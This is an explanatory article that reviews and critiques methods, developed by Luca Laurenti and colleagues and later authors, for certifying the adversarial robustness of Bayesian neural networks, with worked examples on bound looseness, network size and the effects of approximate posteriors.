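# Criticisms and limits of Luca Laurenti's certification of Bayesian neural networks

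## What does the method certify, and how?

Certifying a neural network means proving by computation that its output stays within stated limits for every input in some region, including untested ones. The field grew in response to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a trained network give a wrong answer. A failed search for adversarial examples does not prove that none exist, which matters in aviation or medicine. Many certification methods exist for ordinary networks, whose weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) are fixed after training. These methods do not carry over directly to Bayesian neural networks (BNNs), whose weights have a probability distribution instead of fixed values.

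Luca Laurenti is one of a small group of researchers who built certification methods for Bayesian neural networks. He took his doctorate at Oxford and is a tenure-track assistant professor at the Delft Center for Systems and Control, according to his TU Delft profile, *Dr. L. (Luca) Laurenti*. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker et al., 2020) introduced the method. Matthew Wicker, Laurenti and Andrea Patane contributed equally to that paper, and Marta Kwiatkowska was the fourth author. All four were then at Oxford.

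Training a BNN begins with a prior, a distribution over the weights that the designer chooses before seeing the data. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the data to give the posterior. The posterior probability of a weight vector is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the training labels under a network with those weights. Each weight vector drawn from the posterior defines an ordinary network, so a BNN is in effect a very large weighted collection of ordinary networks, and its prediction is their weighted average.

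Nobody can compute the posterior of a realistic network exactly, because the output depends nonlinearly on the weights, so practitioners approximate it. Variational inference (VI) picks a simple family of distributions, here usually Gaussians that treat the weights as independent, and adjusts the means and spreads to bring the result as close as possible to the true posterior on some measure of divergence. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) makes no assumption about the posterior's shape. It takes a random walk through the space of weights, with steps that follow equations from mechanics, and returns a finite set of sampled weight vectors. With enough steps the samples represent the true posterior correctly, but HMC is hard to run on large networks. In the certification papers, "the posterior" means whichever approximation the training produced, and the certificates apply to that approximation.

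### Probabilistic safety

A certificate needs a specification, a pair (T, S). T is a set of inputs, for example every image that differs from a given photograph by at most ε in each pixel. S is the set of outputs that count as safe for all of them. The method requires that a finite list of linear inequalities describe S, which is enough for conditions such as "class 3 scores higher than every other class". In the 2020 paper Wicker and colleagues define probabilistic safety as

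P_safe(T, S) = Prob( f_w(x) lies in S for every x in T ),

where w is a random draw from the posterior and f_w is the ordinary network with weights w. Later papers call the same quantity probabilistic robustness.

P_safe is the posterior probability that a network behaves safely for every x in T, so a single unsafe input in T disqualifies a network. The inputs have no distribution. A P_safe of 0.97 therefore means that 97% of the networks, weighted by the posterior, behave safely on all of T, not that 97% of the inputs are safe.

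H denotes the set of all weight vectors whose networks meet the specification. P_safe is the posterior probability of H, which is the integral of the posterior density q(w) over H. Deciding whether even one fixed network is safe on all of T is an NP-complete problem, and every known algorithm for such problems can take exponentially long in the worst case, so computing H exactly is impractical. But a lower bound on P_safe needs only part of H. If every network in some region of weight space is safe, P_safe is at least the posterior probability of that region.

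The algorithm collects such regions in the form of weight boxes, each of which gives every weight a range of values:

1. Draw a weight vector from the posterior.
2. Build a box around it by letting each weight move up or down by a margin proportional to that weight's posterior spread.
3. Pass T and the box through the network together, layer by layer, to obtain a range that encloses every output that any input in T and any weights in the box can produce.
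4. Keep the box if the whole range lies in S, and discard it otherwise.
5. After a chosen number of draws, make the kept boxes disjoint and add up their posterior probabilities.

The total is a sound lower bound however the boxes are chosen. Drawing their centres from the posterior is just a heuristic for finding boxes that hold a lot of probability. A wider margin lets a box capture more probability but makes it more likely to fail step 4. Discarding a box doesn't show that any of its networks is unsafe, because the enclosing range may have been too wide to prove that they are all safe.

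For a Gaussian posterior with independent weights, step 5 has a closed formula. If weight j has mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j, and the box lets it run from l_j to u_j, then the probability of the box is

∏_j ½ [ erf( (μ_j − l_j) / (σ_j √2) ) − erf( (μ_j − u_j) / (σ_j √2) ) ],

where erf is the error function, the standard function for areas under a bell curve. Each factor is the probability that one weight falls in its own range, and because the weights are independent the factors multiply. An HMC posterior is a finite list of weight vectors, so there the margin can be zero. Each box shrinks to a single sampled network and contributes that sample's share of the probability.

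### Passing ranges through the network

Step 3 involves most of the technical work. The simpler method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes plain ranges from layer to layer. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and sums the products. Unlike in an ordinary network, the weights vary as well as the inputs. The smallest and largest products of two ranges always occur at combinations of their endpoints, so IBP computes all four combinations for each input, then sums the minimums and maximums separately across the neuron's inputs. The usual activation functions never decrease, so applying the function to both ends of a range gives the new range.

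Linear bound propagation (LBP) encloses each neuron between two linear functions of the inputs and weights, where IBP has only two numbers. A calculation small enough to do by hand shows what this buys. Take an input x between 1 and 2, one uncertain weight w between 1 and 2, and the output y = wx − x. Since y = x(w − 1), the true range is 0 to 2. IBP puts wx between 1 and 4 and x between 1 and 2, and so puts y between 1 − 2 = −1 and 4 − 1 = 3. The lower end combines wx = 1 with x = 2, which would need a weight of one half, outside the box. LBP replaces the product by linear bounds:

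x + w − 1 ≤ wx ≤ 2x + w − 2.

Subtracting x gives w − 1 ≤ y ≤ x + w − 2, so 0 ≤ y ≤ 2, which is the exact range in this case. If "safe" means y ≥ 0, LBP keeps this box and IBP discards it.

LBP is not exact in general, and it is slower than IBP. Its running time grows with the square of the number of hidden layers, while IBP's grows linearly.

### A network with two weights

Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, give an example in which the whole procedure is visible at once. The network has two weights and computes

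y = ReLU( w2 · ReLU( w1 · x ) ),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. Both weights have a standard normal distribution, T contains the single input x = 1, and an output is safe if it is at most 1. Batten and colleagues use the example to draw how much of the safe region different algorithms cover. The probabilities that follow are not in their paper, but anyone can check them from the normal distribution.

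The network fails only if both weights are positive and their product exceeds 1. The probability of this is about 0.052, so the true P_safe is about 0.948. In the box where both weights run from −1 to 1, the inner ReLU lies between 0 and 1, its product with w2 lies between −1 and 1, and the output lies between 0 and 1, so the algorithm keeps the box. Each weight falls in this range with probability 0.683, so the box contributes 0.683² ≈ 0.466 to the certified probability. In a second box, w1 runs from −3 to −1 and w2 from −3 to 3. The inner ReLU is always zero in this box, so the output is zero too. This adds about 0.157 and brings the total to about 0.623.

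So the method has certified "at least 0.623" for a probability whose value is 0.948. The bound is correct but well below the true value, because neither box covers the remaining safe weights. One larger box does not solve the problem. If both weights range from −2 to 2, the output can reach 4, so the algorithm discards the whole box, which holds 0.911 of the posterior probability, of which at most 0.052 belongs to unsafe networks. Many small boxes fitted under the curve w1·w2 = 1 would close most of the gap, and in two dimensions they would take little computation.

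### Upper bounds and the averaged decision

The 2020 method computes only lower bounds on P_safe. In *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), Wicker, Patane and colleagues added upper bounds by also collecting boxes whose entire output range falls outside S. If these unsafe boxes have total probability p, P_safe is at most 1 − p. In the two-weight network, the output is at least 1.21 whenever both weights are between 1.1 and 3. That box has a probability of about 0.018, so P_safe is between 0.623 and 0.982.

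The same preprint introduced a second property, decision robustness. P_safe concerns the individual networks in the posterior, but a BNN in use normally combines them into one prediction. For classification, it averages the class probabilities over the posterior and picks the class with the highest average. For regression, it predicts the average output. Decision robustness holds if this prediction stays in S for every input in T.

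Neither property implies the other. Suppose a posterior consists of three equally likely networks, T consists of three inputs, and there are two classes. Each network gives the right class a probability of 0.9 on two of the inputs and 0.3 on the other, and no two networks fail on the same input. None of the networks is safe on all of T, so P_safe is 0. Yet the average on every input is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3)/3 = 0.7, so the BNN decides correctly everywhere. Conversely, if 60% of the posterior gives the right class a probability of 0.51 on every input and the other 40% gives it 0, P_safe is 0.6, but the average is about 0.31 and the decision is wrong.

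D_safe denotes the average output that the method bounds. Its boxes do not have to be safe. The algorithm takes disjoint boxes J_i, finds the lowest value of the relevant output in each, weights these values by posterior probability, and assumes the worst for all the weights that no box covers:

lower bound on D_safe = Σ_i P(J_i) · m_i + σ_L · ( 1 − Σ_i P(J_i) ).

Here m_i is a lower bound on the output for any input in T and any weights in J_i, and σ_L is the lowest value the output can take, which is 0 for a class probability. If the boxes hold 0.8 of the posterior and the right class has a probability of at least 0.9 throughout them, the average is at least 0.72 whatever the remaining networks predict. The upper bound uses the highest value in each box and assumes 1 for the rest of the posterior.

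In 2023 Wicker and colleagues illustrated lower and upper bounds with a BNN that tells speed-limit signs from warning signs. For every image within 2/255 per pixel of a photograph of a 50 km/h sign, the averaged probability of "speed limit" is at least 0.81, so no adversarial example exists in that set. For a nonsense sign, the upper bounds on both classes stay below 0.75, which Wicker and colleagues count as certifying that the BNN is unsure. The published version of *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, in the proceedings of the 2024 Formal Methods conference) uses decision robustness rather than P_safe for chest X-rays, because a wrong diagnosis is dangerous. It reports useful bounds for networks trained on a robust likelihood, an objective that also scores worst-case perturbed inputs.

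### Certainty and statistical confidence

Before any of this, Laurenti and the same three colleagues, with Luca Cardelli and Nicola Paoletti, had approached the problem by sampling. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, drew networks from the posterior one at a time, checked each with an existing method for ordinary networks, and estimated the probability from the share that failed. The user chooses an error θ and a probability γ of exceeding it. A standard inequality then gives a sufficient number of draws:

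n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²).

292 draws are enough when both parameters are set to 0.075, as in all their experiments. A sharper rule reduces this to fewer than 200 when the probability is clearly close to 0 or 1.

On the two-weight network, this procedure's estimate would be within 0.075 of the true value, 0.948, in at least 92.5% of runs, which is much more informative than "at least 0.623". In the other runs the estimate may be further off, and the output would not show it. Wicker and colleagues argued in 2023 that such guarantees may not be enough for safety-critical uses. Their own bounds hold with probability 1.

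That certainty is harder to get for larger networks, because the boxes have to cover the posterior's probability weight by weight, whereas 292 draws are enough for two weights or two million. The difficulty with sampling is checking each sampled network. In 2019 Cardelli and colleagues could run their verifier only on one small feature of each handwritten digit. For whole images they used known attacks instead, which can miss adversarial examples.

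### The results reported in 2020

Two experiments gave evidence that guaranteed bounds could also be informative. The first used data from a vertical collision-avoidance system for aircraft, which maps four measurements of an encounter to one of nine advisories. Wicker and colleagues trained a BNN with one hidden layer of 512 neurons and tested four properties. Two required the network to recommend a fast descent, or a fast climb, throughout a given region of encounters, and the other two required that it never do so in another region. With 2,000 to 10,500 sampled boxes, the lower bounds on P_safe ranged from 0.9701 to 0.9999. LBP raised the lowest bound from 0.9701 to 0.9867 but took 628 seconds, compared with 117 for IBP.

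The second experiment concerned network size. Laurenti and colleagues certified networks trained on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The largest had almost a million parameters or more, and the abstract refers to "millions". For a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, and pixel changes of at most 0.001, the average bound over 100 images was within 5% of an estimate from 500 sampled networks. With 256 neurons per layer, more than half of the images had a certified P_safe above 0.9. These are the published figures. Batten and colleagues later found an error in the accompanying code, though not in the method, that made the computed bounds too high.

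## How loose are the bounds, and how large a network can they cover?

The lower bounds on P_safe can fall short of the true value because bound propagation may fail to prove that a safe box is safe, or because the boxes it does prove safe may contain little of the posterior mass. Both problems get worse as the network grows, and each makes the other harder to fix.

### Why size matters

Propagation error builds up from layer to layer. Suppose a network has layers of 100 neurons, fixed weights of +0.1 or −0.1, and no activation functions. If each input can move by up to δ, a neuron in the first layer can move by up to 100 × 0.1 × δ = 10δ, and some input does move it that far. But different neurons reach their extremes at different inputs. IBP keeps only the range of each neuron, so it treats all the extremes as possible at once, which gives 100δ at the second layer and 1,000δ at the third.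 With weights of the same size, wider layers raise the factor of 10, and deeper networks apply it more often. Uncertain weights widen every range further. LBP slows this growth but doesn't stop it. Wicker and colleagues note in the 2023 preprint that, because of this error, their bounds may not converge to the true values however many boxes they draw.

The second cause, separate from propagation, is that a box of fixed width contains less of the posterior as the number of weights grows. If a range of λ standard deviations either side of the mean contains a share p of one weight's distribution, a box of that width over k independent weights contains at most p^k. For three standard deviations, p is about 0.997, but Batten and colleagues point out that over 1,000 weights the box contains less than 8% of the posterior.

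That is the best case, in which the box is centred on the mean. The algorithm instead centres its boxes on random draws. Each weight then contributes a factor of erf(λ/2) ≈ 0.966 on average, and the product over 1,000 weights is about 10⁻¹⁵. Drawing more boxes of the same width does not solve the problem, because with 10,000 weights at least 275 billion disjoint boxes would be needed to contain half of the posterior probability.

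Widening the boxes helps much more. A centred box needs a margin of 3.4 standard deviations to hold half of the posterior for 1,000 weights, and only 5.0 for a million. But a wider box is also harder to prove safe, as in the two-weight network.

### The error in the 2020 code

The algorithm printed in the 2020 paper multiplies the per-weight probabilities within each box, then adds the products across boxes. Batten and colleagues discovered that the accompanying code worked in the opposite order. For each weight, it merged the ranges from all the boxes and computed the probability of the merged range, then multiplied these probabilities across weights.

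For example, suppose two weights have standard normal distributions and the algorithm has kept two safe boxes, [−3, 0] × [−3, 0] and [0, 3] × [0, 3]. Each box has probability 0.249, so the correct total is 0.497. The faulty calculation merges the two ranges of each weight into [−3, 3], which has probability 0.997, and returns 0.997² ≈ 0.995. This total includes the two unchecked quarters of the square. With ten weights, the corresponding pair of boxes has a total probability of 0.002, but the faulty calculation gives 0.973.

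Batten and colleagues judged that the method was correct but that the published values were large overestimates. They asked two machine-learning experts to check that part of the code, without suggesting that it might contain an error, and both found the same error. They then reran the MNIST networks with corrected code, but not the 2020 aircraft experiment, so their paper gives no corrected values for that experiment's bounds of 0.97 and above.

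### Boxes that expand

Another weakness of a fixed margin is that a width that suits one image may be too large or too small for the next. Batten and colleagues therefore size each box individually. Their first method, Pure Iterative Expansion (PIE), starts with a small box around a sampled weight vector and widens it in equal steps for as long as LBP can prove it safe. Gradient-guided Iterative Expansion (GIE) also calculates how the safety condition changes with each weight, and widens the box more in the directions that do not bring it closer to failure. For example, a weight feeding a ReLU neuron that currently outputs zero can often change somewhat without affecting the network's output.

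With the same draws and the same starting width, PIE never does worse than fixed boxes, because it begins with the same box. Batten and colleagues make the same claim for GIE, but GIE's first box is larger than the fixed one and could in principle fail where the fixed one passes.

They compared the methods using the same number of LBP calls per image, after tuning the width of the fixed boxes by grid search. The table gives the average certified P_safe for some of their MNIST networks.

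| Hidden layers × neurons | Pixel change | Fixed boxes | PIE | GIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 128 | 0.025 | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
| 1 × 512 | 0.025 | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| 2 × 50 | 0.01 | 58.6% | 67.3% | 71.8% |
| 2 × 256 | 0.001 | 72.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| 2 × 512 | 0.001 | 22.0% | 22.0% | 26.1% |
| 2 × 1024 | 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Expansion roughly doubles or triples the bounds for networks with one hidden layer. It does little to raise the bounds for the larger two-layer networks, even though those have unusually narrow posteriors. The 2020 paper had reported an average bound within 5% of a sampling estimate for a 2 × 512 network. The bound of zero for the largest network may be partly due to that network's poor accuracy, since it classified only 68% of images correctly and none under attack.

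These averages mostly combine images that get an almost complete certificate with images that get almost none. For a network with one layer of 256 neurons, 89.1% of the correctly classified images had a certified P_safe either above 99.9% or below 0.1%, so the average of about 50% mostly reflects a near-even split between the two groups. The product formula helps to explain this split. In a network with 100,000 weights, a centred box holds about 0.2% of the posterior at a margin of four standard deviations and 94% at five. If LBP can still prove the wider box safe for an image, the probability certified by that box rises from almost zero to about 94%.

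Batten and colleagues call their methods extremely sensitive to the number of parameters. As the network grows, the result depends less on using many boxes and more on proving a single large box safe, which is where bound propagation is weakest. They expect tighter verification procedures to ease both problems, but they didn't test any. For most of their networks, a gap remains between the certified value and an estimate from 50 sampled networks.

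### The original group's later papers

The 2023 preprint predates the published correction, but its treatment of overlapping boxes is sound. Wicker and colleagues use Bonferroni inequalities, which cut off the exact formula for a union after a few terms. Adding the probabilities of all the boxes and subtracting those of every pairwise overlap gives a total that never exceeds the true probability. The overlap of two boxes is also a box, so the usual product formula applies. The bound can be loose, however. If three almost identical boxes each hold 0.4 of the posterior, the bound is about 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, although their union holds about 0.4.

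In the preprint, Wicker and colleagues also acknowledge the method's main limitation, which is that it has to divide up the space of weights, while verifiers for ordinary networks do not. They write that both the amount of computation and the looseness of the bounds grow quadratically with the number of neurons in successive layers. This looks too optimistic for boxes of fixed width, because doubling the neurons in two successive layers quadruples the number of weights between them. The share of the posterior that a box holds in those weights is then raised to the fourth power, falling for example from 10% to 0.01%. Wicker and colleagues suggest adapting the boxes to the variance of each weight, or splitting them repeatedly where the bound is poor, but expect a sharp increase in computing time.

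Some of the preprint's results are hard to reconcile with its formulas. On MNIST, Wicker and colleagues bound the averaged decision of a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, using five boxes with a margin of 2.5 standard deviations. Counting biases, the network has 784 × 128 + 128 + 128 × 10 + 10 = 101,770 weights. A range of 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean contains 98.758% of a Gaussian. By the printed product formula, each box therefore contains at most 0.98758 to the power of 101,770 of the posterior, and all five together contain less than 10⁻⁵⁵⁰. The formula for D_safe uses the worst case for everything outside the boxes, so the bounds should be indistinguishable from 0 and 1. Yet the reported lower bound for the correct class averages above 0.5 for pixel changes up to 0.075.

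The Bonferroni inequalities do not remove the discrepancy, because the total probability of overlapping boxes cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities. The definition of the margin does not remove it either. The pseudocode scales the margin by the posterior variance, while the description of the experiments uses standard deviations, but scaling by the variance would make the box even narrower for any weight with a standard deviation below 1.

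Two other experiments raise the same question. In a collision-avoidance system built from networks with 125 hidden neurons, five boxes of the stated width hold less than 0.001% of the posterior, yet the preprint reports a P_safe above 0.98 for 74% of 1.8 million regions of encounters. The traffic-sign network behind the bound of 0.81 has 471,000 parameters, and the three boxes of three standard deviations used for it also hold almost none of the posterior. None of the papers includes this calculation, which shows that the printed settings are inconsistent with the reported bounds but does not show why.

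In the main text of their 2024 paper, Wicker and colleagues do not mention the error in the 2020 code. They cite Batten and colleagues there, but describe the cited method as mixed-integer linear programming, an exact optimisation technique. Batten and colleagues in fact use LBP, and explain that mixed-integer methods cannot handle BNNs directly because uncertain weights in successive layers multiply each other.

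The 2024 paper shows more clearly how depth and width affect the bounds. With ordinary training and pixel changes of 0.001, Wicker and colleagues certify a P_safe above 0.7 for every one-layer MNIST network they tried, whatever its width, but have difficulty with deeper ones. When they train on a robust likelihood, the bounds begin to fall only at three wide layers, even with pixel changes thirty times as large. For a four-layer convolutional network trained on chest X-rays, also with a robust likelihood, the lower bounds on D_safe fall as image resolution rises but remain informative at 128 × 128 pixels. At 224 × 224, Wicker and colleagues could not certify that the network's predictions are uncertain on unfamiliar images.

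### Bounding the output layer by layer

Another way to address the size problem is to give up weight boxes. *BNN-DP* (2023), which Laurenti wrote with Steven Adams, Andrea Patanè and Morteza Lahijanian, bounds the average output directly, one layer at a time.

An example with a single neuron shows why this can be so much tighter. The neuron has 500 inputs, all equal to 1, and 500 independent Gaussian weights with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. A box of three standard deviations bounds the sum between −1,500σ and 1,500σ, but the sum reaches those extremes only if all 500 weights sit at the same end of their ranges, which is extremely improbable. The sum of independent Gaussians is itself Gaussian, so one calculation per neuron can replace a search over the 500 weights. Here the sum has a standard deviation of √500 σ ≈ 22σ, and its average after a ReLU is 22σ/√(2π), or about 9σ.

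To extend this to a whole network, Adams and colleagues work backwards from the output. Let V_k(z) be the average final output when hidden layer k produces the values z. If the weights of different layers are independent, then

V_{k−1}(z) = E[ V_k( φ( W_{k−1} z ) ) ],

where φ is the activation function, W_{k−1} contains the weights leading into layer k, and the average runs over those weights alone. (Biases are left out here.) The last function in the chain, V_0(x), is the BNN's average output for input x. This is dynamic programming, the "DP" of the title: solving a large problem through a chain of smaller ones.

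The functions V_k are too complicated to handle exactly, so the algorithm encloses each one between piecewise linear functions before taking the next step back. It divides the possible outputs of each layer into regions, but not the weights. Two regions per hidden layer were enough in almost all the experiments. The basic computation grows polynomially with the number of layers and neurons, but the computation needed to divide the regions further grows exponentially with the width of the layers.

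The measured gains are relative to a method by Berrada and colleagues (2021), whose "functional Lagrangian" turns the verification problem into an easier optimisation problem that still yields a bound. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) describes it as a general framework that also covers random inputs and other probabilistic models. According to Adams and colleagues, its serious drawback for BNNs is that it needs weights with a limited range, so it cuts off the tails of every Gaussian. This truncation also causes an exponential loss. For a network with two hidden layers of 48 neurons, cutting at three standard deviations leaves 0.1% of the posterior, and the bound is sound only for that part.

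BNN-DP gave much tighter bounds than the functional Lagrangian in most tests, even though it accounts for the whole posterior. On data from a robot arm, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, the gap between its upper and lower bounds averaged 0.97, against 9,421 for the functional Lagrangian with the posterior cut off at five standard deviations. On MNIST, with one layer of 512 neurons, BNN-DP certified the decision for pixel changes up to 0.0131 on average, against 0.0070. The functional Lagrangian did slightly better on convolutional networks.

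Depth remains a problem for BNN-DP too. With three layers of 256 neurons, its gap for the robot arm was 69, although each input could move by only 0.0005. This is about 50,000 times smaller than the other method's gap of 3.4 million, but still too wide to be useful.

Adams and colleagues did not compare BNN-DP with the 2020 weight-box method, so these factors do not measure progress over it. The two methods also measure different things, since BNN-DP bounds the averaged decision and cannot be used to determine what share of the posterior's networks is safe. Adams and colleagues do acknowledge that dividing up the weights makes the 2020 method applicable only to small networks or small variances, and two of them, Laurenti and Patanè, co-wrote the 2020 paper.

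The size of network that can be certified therefore depends on the property and the training. For P_safe with ordinary training, the corrected MNIST results reach their limit between 512 and 1,024 neurons in each of two layers, for pixel changes of only 0.001. For the averaged decision, BNN-DP certified MNIST networks with three layers of 64 neurons, but only for pixel changes up to about 0.003. Robust training makes it possible to certify deeper networks and larger changes. Other recent work on probabilistic verification does not necessarily raise these limits. For instance, *BaB-prob* (2025) verifies networks with fixed weights under random input noise, so it does not need to cover a posterior.

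## How much does a certificate depend on the prior and the approximate posterior?

Every bound described so far is relative to some distribution q over the weights. In Wicker and colleagues' 2020 paper, the proposition that turns P_safe into an integral assumes that the weights follow q. The proof does not need q to be the exact Bayesian posterior, so the algorithm would return an equally sound bound for a made-up q.

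Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that q and the exact posterior give to any one set of weights. The safe weights are such a set, so a bound of 0.9 under q guarantees at least 0.9 − δ under the exact posterior. The certification papers don't include this correction because δ is hard to bound usefully in practice. VI minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between q and the exact posterior, but its value can be computed only up to an unknown constant during training. Even a known value would rarely help, because the standard inequality δ ≤ √(KL/2) is uninformative once the divergence reaches 2, which in a network with 100,000 weights is an average of only 0.00002 per weight.

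Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, take the trained model as given and conclude that the inference method adds no error to the certificate. This is a good answer for an engineer, because the deployed system predicts from the approximate posterior q and never uses the exact posterior. But it gives up part of the Bayesian interpretation, because a P_safe of 0.97 then describes the trained model and need not match the confidence that the prior and the data justify.

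### What VI leaves out

The Gaussian that VI returns usually treats the weights as independent. A small example with an exact answer shows how much this can matter. The output is y = w1·x1 + w2·x2, and the exact posterior is Gaussian, with both means 0, both variances 1 and a correlation of 0.9. T contains only the input (1, 1), and an output is safe if it is at most 2. The output at (1, 1) is w1 + w2, which has variance 3.8, so the exact P_safe is 0.848.

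The independent Gaussian with the smallest KL divergence has variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 for each weight. The box where both weights lie between −1 and 1 is safe and contains 0.957 of this Gaussian's probability. The algorithm therefore certifies a probability of at least 0.957, which is correct for q but well above the exact value of 0.848. With a correlation of −0.9, the certificate would be the same but the exact value would be almost 1, so the error can go in either direction. This form of VI does tend to choose a Gaussian that is too narrow, because it penalises q heavily for putting probability where the exact posterior has little.

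The method does not require independent weights. For correlated weights, where the product formula does not apply, Wicker and colleagues proposed in 2020 to estimate the probability of each box by random sampling. A sampled estimate can be too high, so the total would hold only with some stated confidence.

### What HMC samples can support

The 2020 paper made the same proposal for HMC. By 2023 Wicker and colleagues had replaced it with the margin of zero described earlier. With that margin, no posterior probability lies outside the sampled networks, and bound propagation only has to cover the range of inputs. It is also faster. In their collision-avoidance tests, each bound took 0.073 seconds with HMC and 0.544 with VI.

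With HMC, the certificate covers only a finite list of networks. If HMC returns 100 samples and the algorithm proves them all safe, P_safe for the list is exactly 1. If the samples were independent draws from the exact posterior, one could also conclude with 95% confidence that less than 3% of that posterior is unsafe. But successive HMC samples are usually correlated, which weakens this conclusion. A claim about the exact posterior is therefore statistical again, like the 2019 guarantees that the later work was meant to improve on.

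Variational inference has a similar limit when a BNN predicts by averaging a few sampled networks, because the 2021 certificates cover one fixed set of samples. Wicker and colleagues note that a system that draws new samples for every prediction also needs confidence intervals.

The 2023 paper compares variational inference (VI) and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on collision avoidance, using the gap between the lower and upper bounds on D_safe. The gap averaged 0.08 for VI and never exceeded about 0.16. It averaged 0.11 for HMC, but reached as high as 0.72 on a few inputs. Wicker and colleagues take HMC's higher average lower bound as a sign of greater robustness, and suggest that its large gaps arise because it is more uncertain where there is little data.

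The experiment cannot separate these explanations from others, because the two networks also differed in prior variance, which was 0.5 for VI and 2.5 for HMC. The VI figures also have the problem described in the previous section. Boxes of the stated width hold almost none of the posterior, so the VI gap should have been almost 1. The HMC figures do not have this problem, because the samples account for the whole list.

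### Narrow posteriors are easier to certify

Batten and colleagues found that the MNIST networks from 2020 have posterior standard deviations of about 0.00001. If a neuron has 784 inputs between 0 and 1, and its weight box extends five standard deviations either side of its centre, moving every weight from the centre to the edge changes the neuron's sum by at most 784 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.04. With standard deviations of 0.001, the change can reach about 4, which is enough to switch many neurons on or off. At the smaller width, the networks in a box that holds nearly the whole posterior are almost identical, so certifying the box is close to certifying a single network with fixed weights. This helps explain why so many images had a certified P_safe close to 0 or 1.

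For comparison, Batten and colleagues trained two networks with posterior standard deviations near 0.001. One of them, with two layers of 150 neurons, classified 92% of images correctly, as did the 2020 network, which has two layers of 256 neurons and a wider posterior. Under attack with pixel changes of up to 0.05, accuracy fell to 16% for the narrow posterior and 54% for the wider one. For pixel changes of 0.001, the best average certificate was 74.0% for the narrow posterior and 56.4% for the wider one. The network that was easier to attack therefore got the better certificate, although the two also differ in size and training, so this is not a controlled test of posterior width. An inference method that understates uncertainty can thus look better on this measure, and independent-Gaussian VI tends to understate it.

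The prior matters most for weights that the data do not constrain. Suppose 60 pixels at the edge of the image are black in every training example. The weights attached to them never affect a training prediction, so under an independent prior their exact posterior is the prior, however many such images the training set contains. But T allows an attacker to brighten those pixels. If each can rise by 0.025, the largest shift they can cause in a first-layer neuron averages 0.85 for a prior variance of 0.5, and 1.89 for a variance of 2.5.

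The same reasoning can be used to check the training. For a weight that the data do not constrain, the best independent Gaussian approximation is also the prior. Batten and colleagues used a prior standard deviation of 1 and obtained posterior standard deviations near 0.001. If the weights on permanently black pixels also have standard deviations near 0.001, training did not reach even the best independent Gaussian. The certificate is still valid for the distribution that training produced.

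### Training for the certificate

The robust likelihood deals with weak certificates by changing what the posterior rewards. For an image x with label y, the 2021 version scores a weight vector by

λ · p_clean + (1 − λ) · p_worst,

where p_clean is the probability that the network gives the right label on x, and p_worst is the lowest probability it gives that label anywhere within the permitted perturbation. Computing p_worst exactly is intractable, so training uses a lower bound from IBP. In the experiments λ was 0.25.

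Suppose network A gives the right label a probability of 0.95 on the clean image and 0.10 in the worst case, while network B gives 0.90 and 0.80. The standard likelihood is slightly higher for A. The robust likelihood is 0.31 for A and 0.83 for B, a ratio of 2.64. Likelihoods multiply across images, so over ten such images B's robust likelihood would be about 16,000 times A's.

Wicker and colleagues tested this on MNIST with one hidden layer of 512 neurons and pixel changes of up to 0.1. They measured the share of test images for which the averaged prediction is provably correct. With the standard likelihood, this share was zero for every inference method. Training on images perturbed by an attack raised accuracy under that attack to around 80% but left the certified share at zero. With the robust likelihood and IBP, the certified share reached 75%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs,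 it reached about 50% for changes of 1/255.

For comparison, the corrected average P_safe for an ordinarily trained network of the same shape was at most 37%, at pixel changes of only 0.025. The two figures measure different properties, and the 2021 certificates use fixed samples, so they don't have to cover a continuous posterior. But within the 2021 experiment the network, data and verifier stayed the same, and the difference in results came from the likelihood.

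The highest MNIST figure came from SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the successive weight vectors produced by ordinary training. HMC had a lower figure even though it comes closest to the exact posterior in principle, so a more accurate approximation of the posterior is not necessarily easier to certify.

The robust likelihood addresses the complaint that certificates for BNNs are too weak to use, but it does not bring q closer to the posterior of the original model, because it replaces that model with another. The new model is also less conventional than Wicker and colleagues suggest. They call the robust likelihood a well-defined probability, but each label gets its own worst case, so the values need not sum to 1. If a two-class network gives class 1 a probability between 0.3 and 0.8 across the perturbed images, the worst case is 0.3 for class 1 and 0.2 for class 2, which sum to 0.5. The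 result is still a usable distribution over weights, but the robust likelihood is better understood as a score for robustness than as a model of how the labels arose.

Robust training can also reduce accuracy. In the 2023 traffic-sign experiment, ordinary training gave 98% accuracy but no certificate for any tested image. Robust training gave certificates for 53.8% of the images studied, but accuracy was only 72%. Wicker and colleagues themselves say that this level of accuracy does not warrant deployment.

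### Are Bayesian networks robust without special training?

Part of the interest in certifying BNNs came from the hope that averaging over the posterior would by itself protect a network. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020), by Ginevra Carbone, Laurenti and four others, gave a theoretical argument for this in the case of attacks that follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest.

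In a linear model, for example, brightening a pixel that is black in every training image changes the output in proportion to a weight that the training data don't constrain. Under a prior symmetric about zero, this weight is as likely to be negative as positive. The output of every sampled network changes, but the changes cancel when the outputs are averaged.

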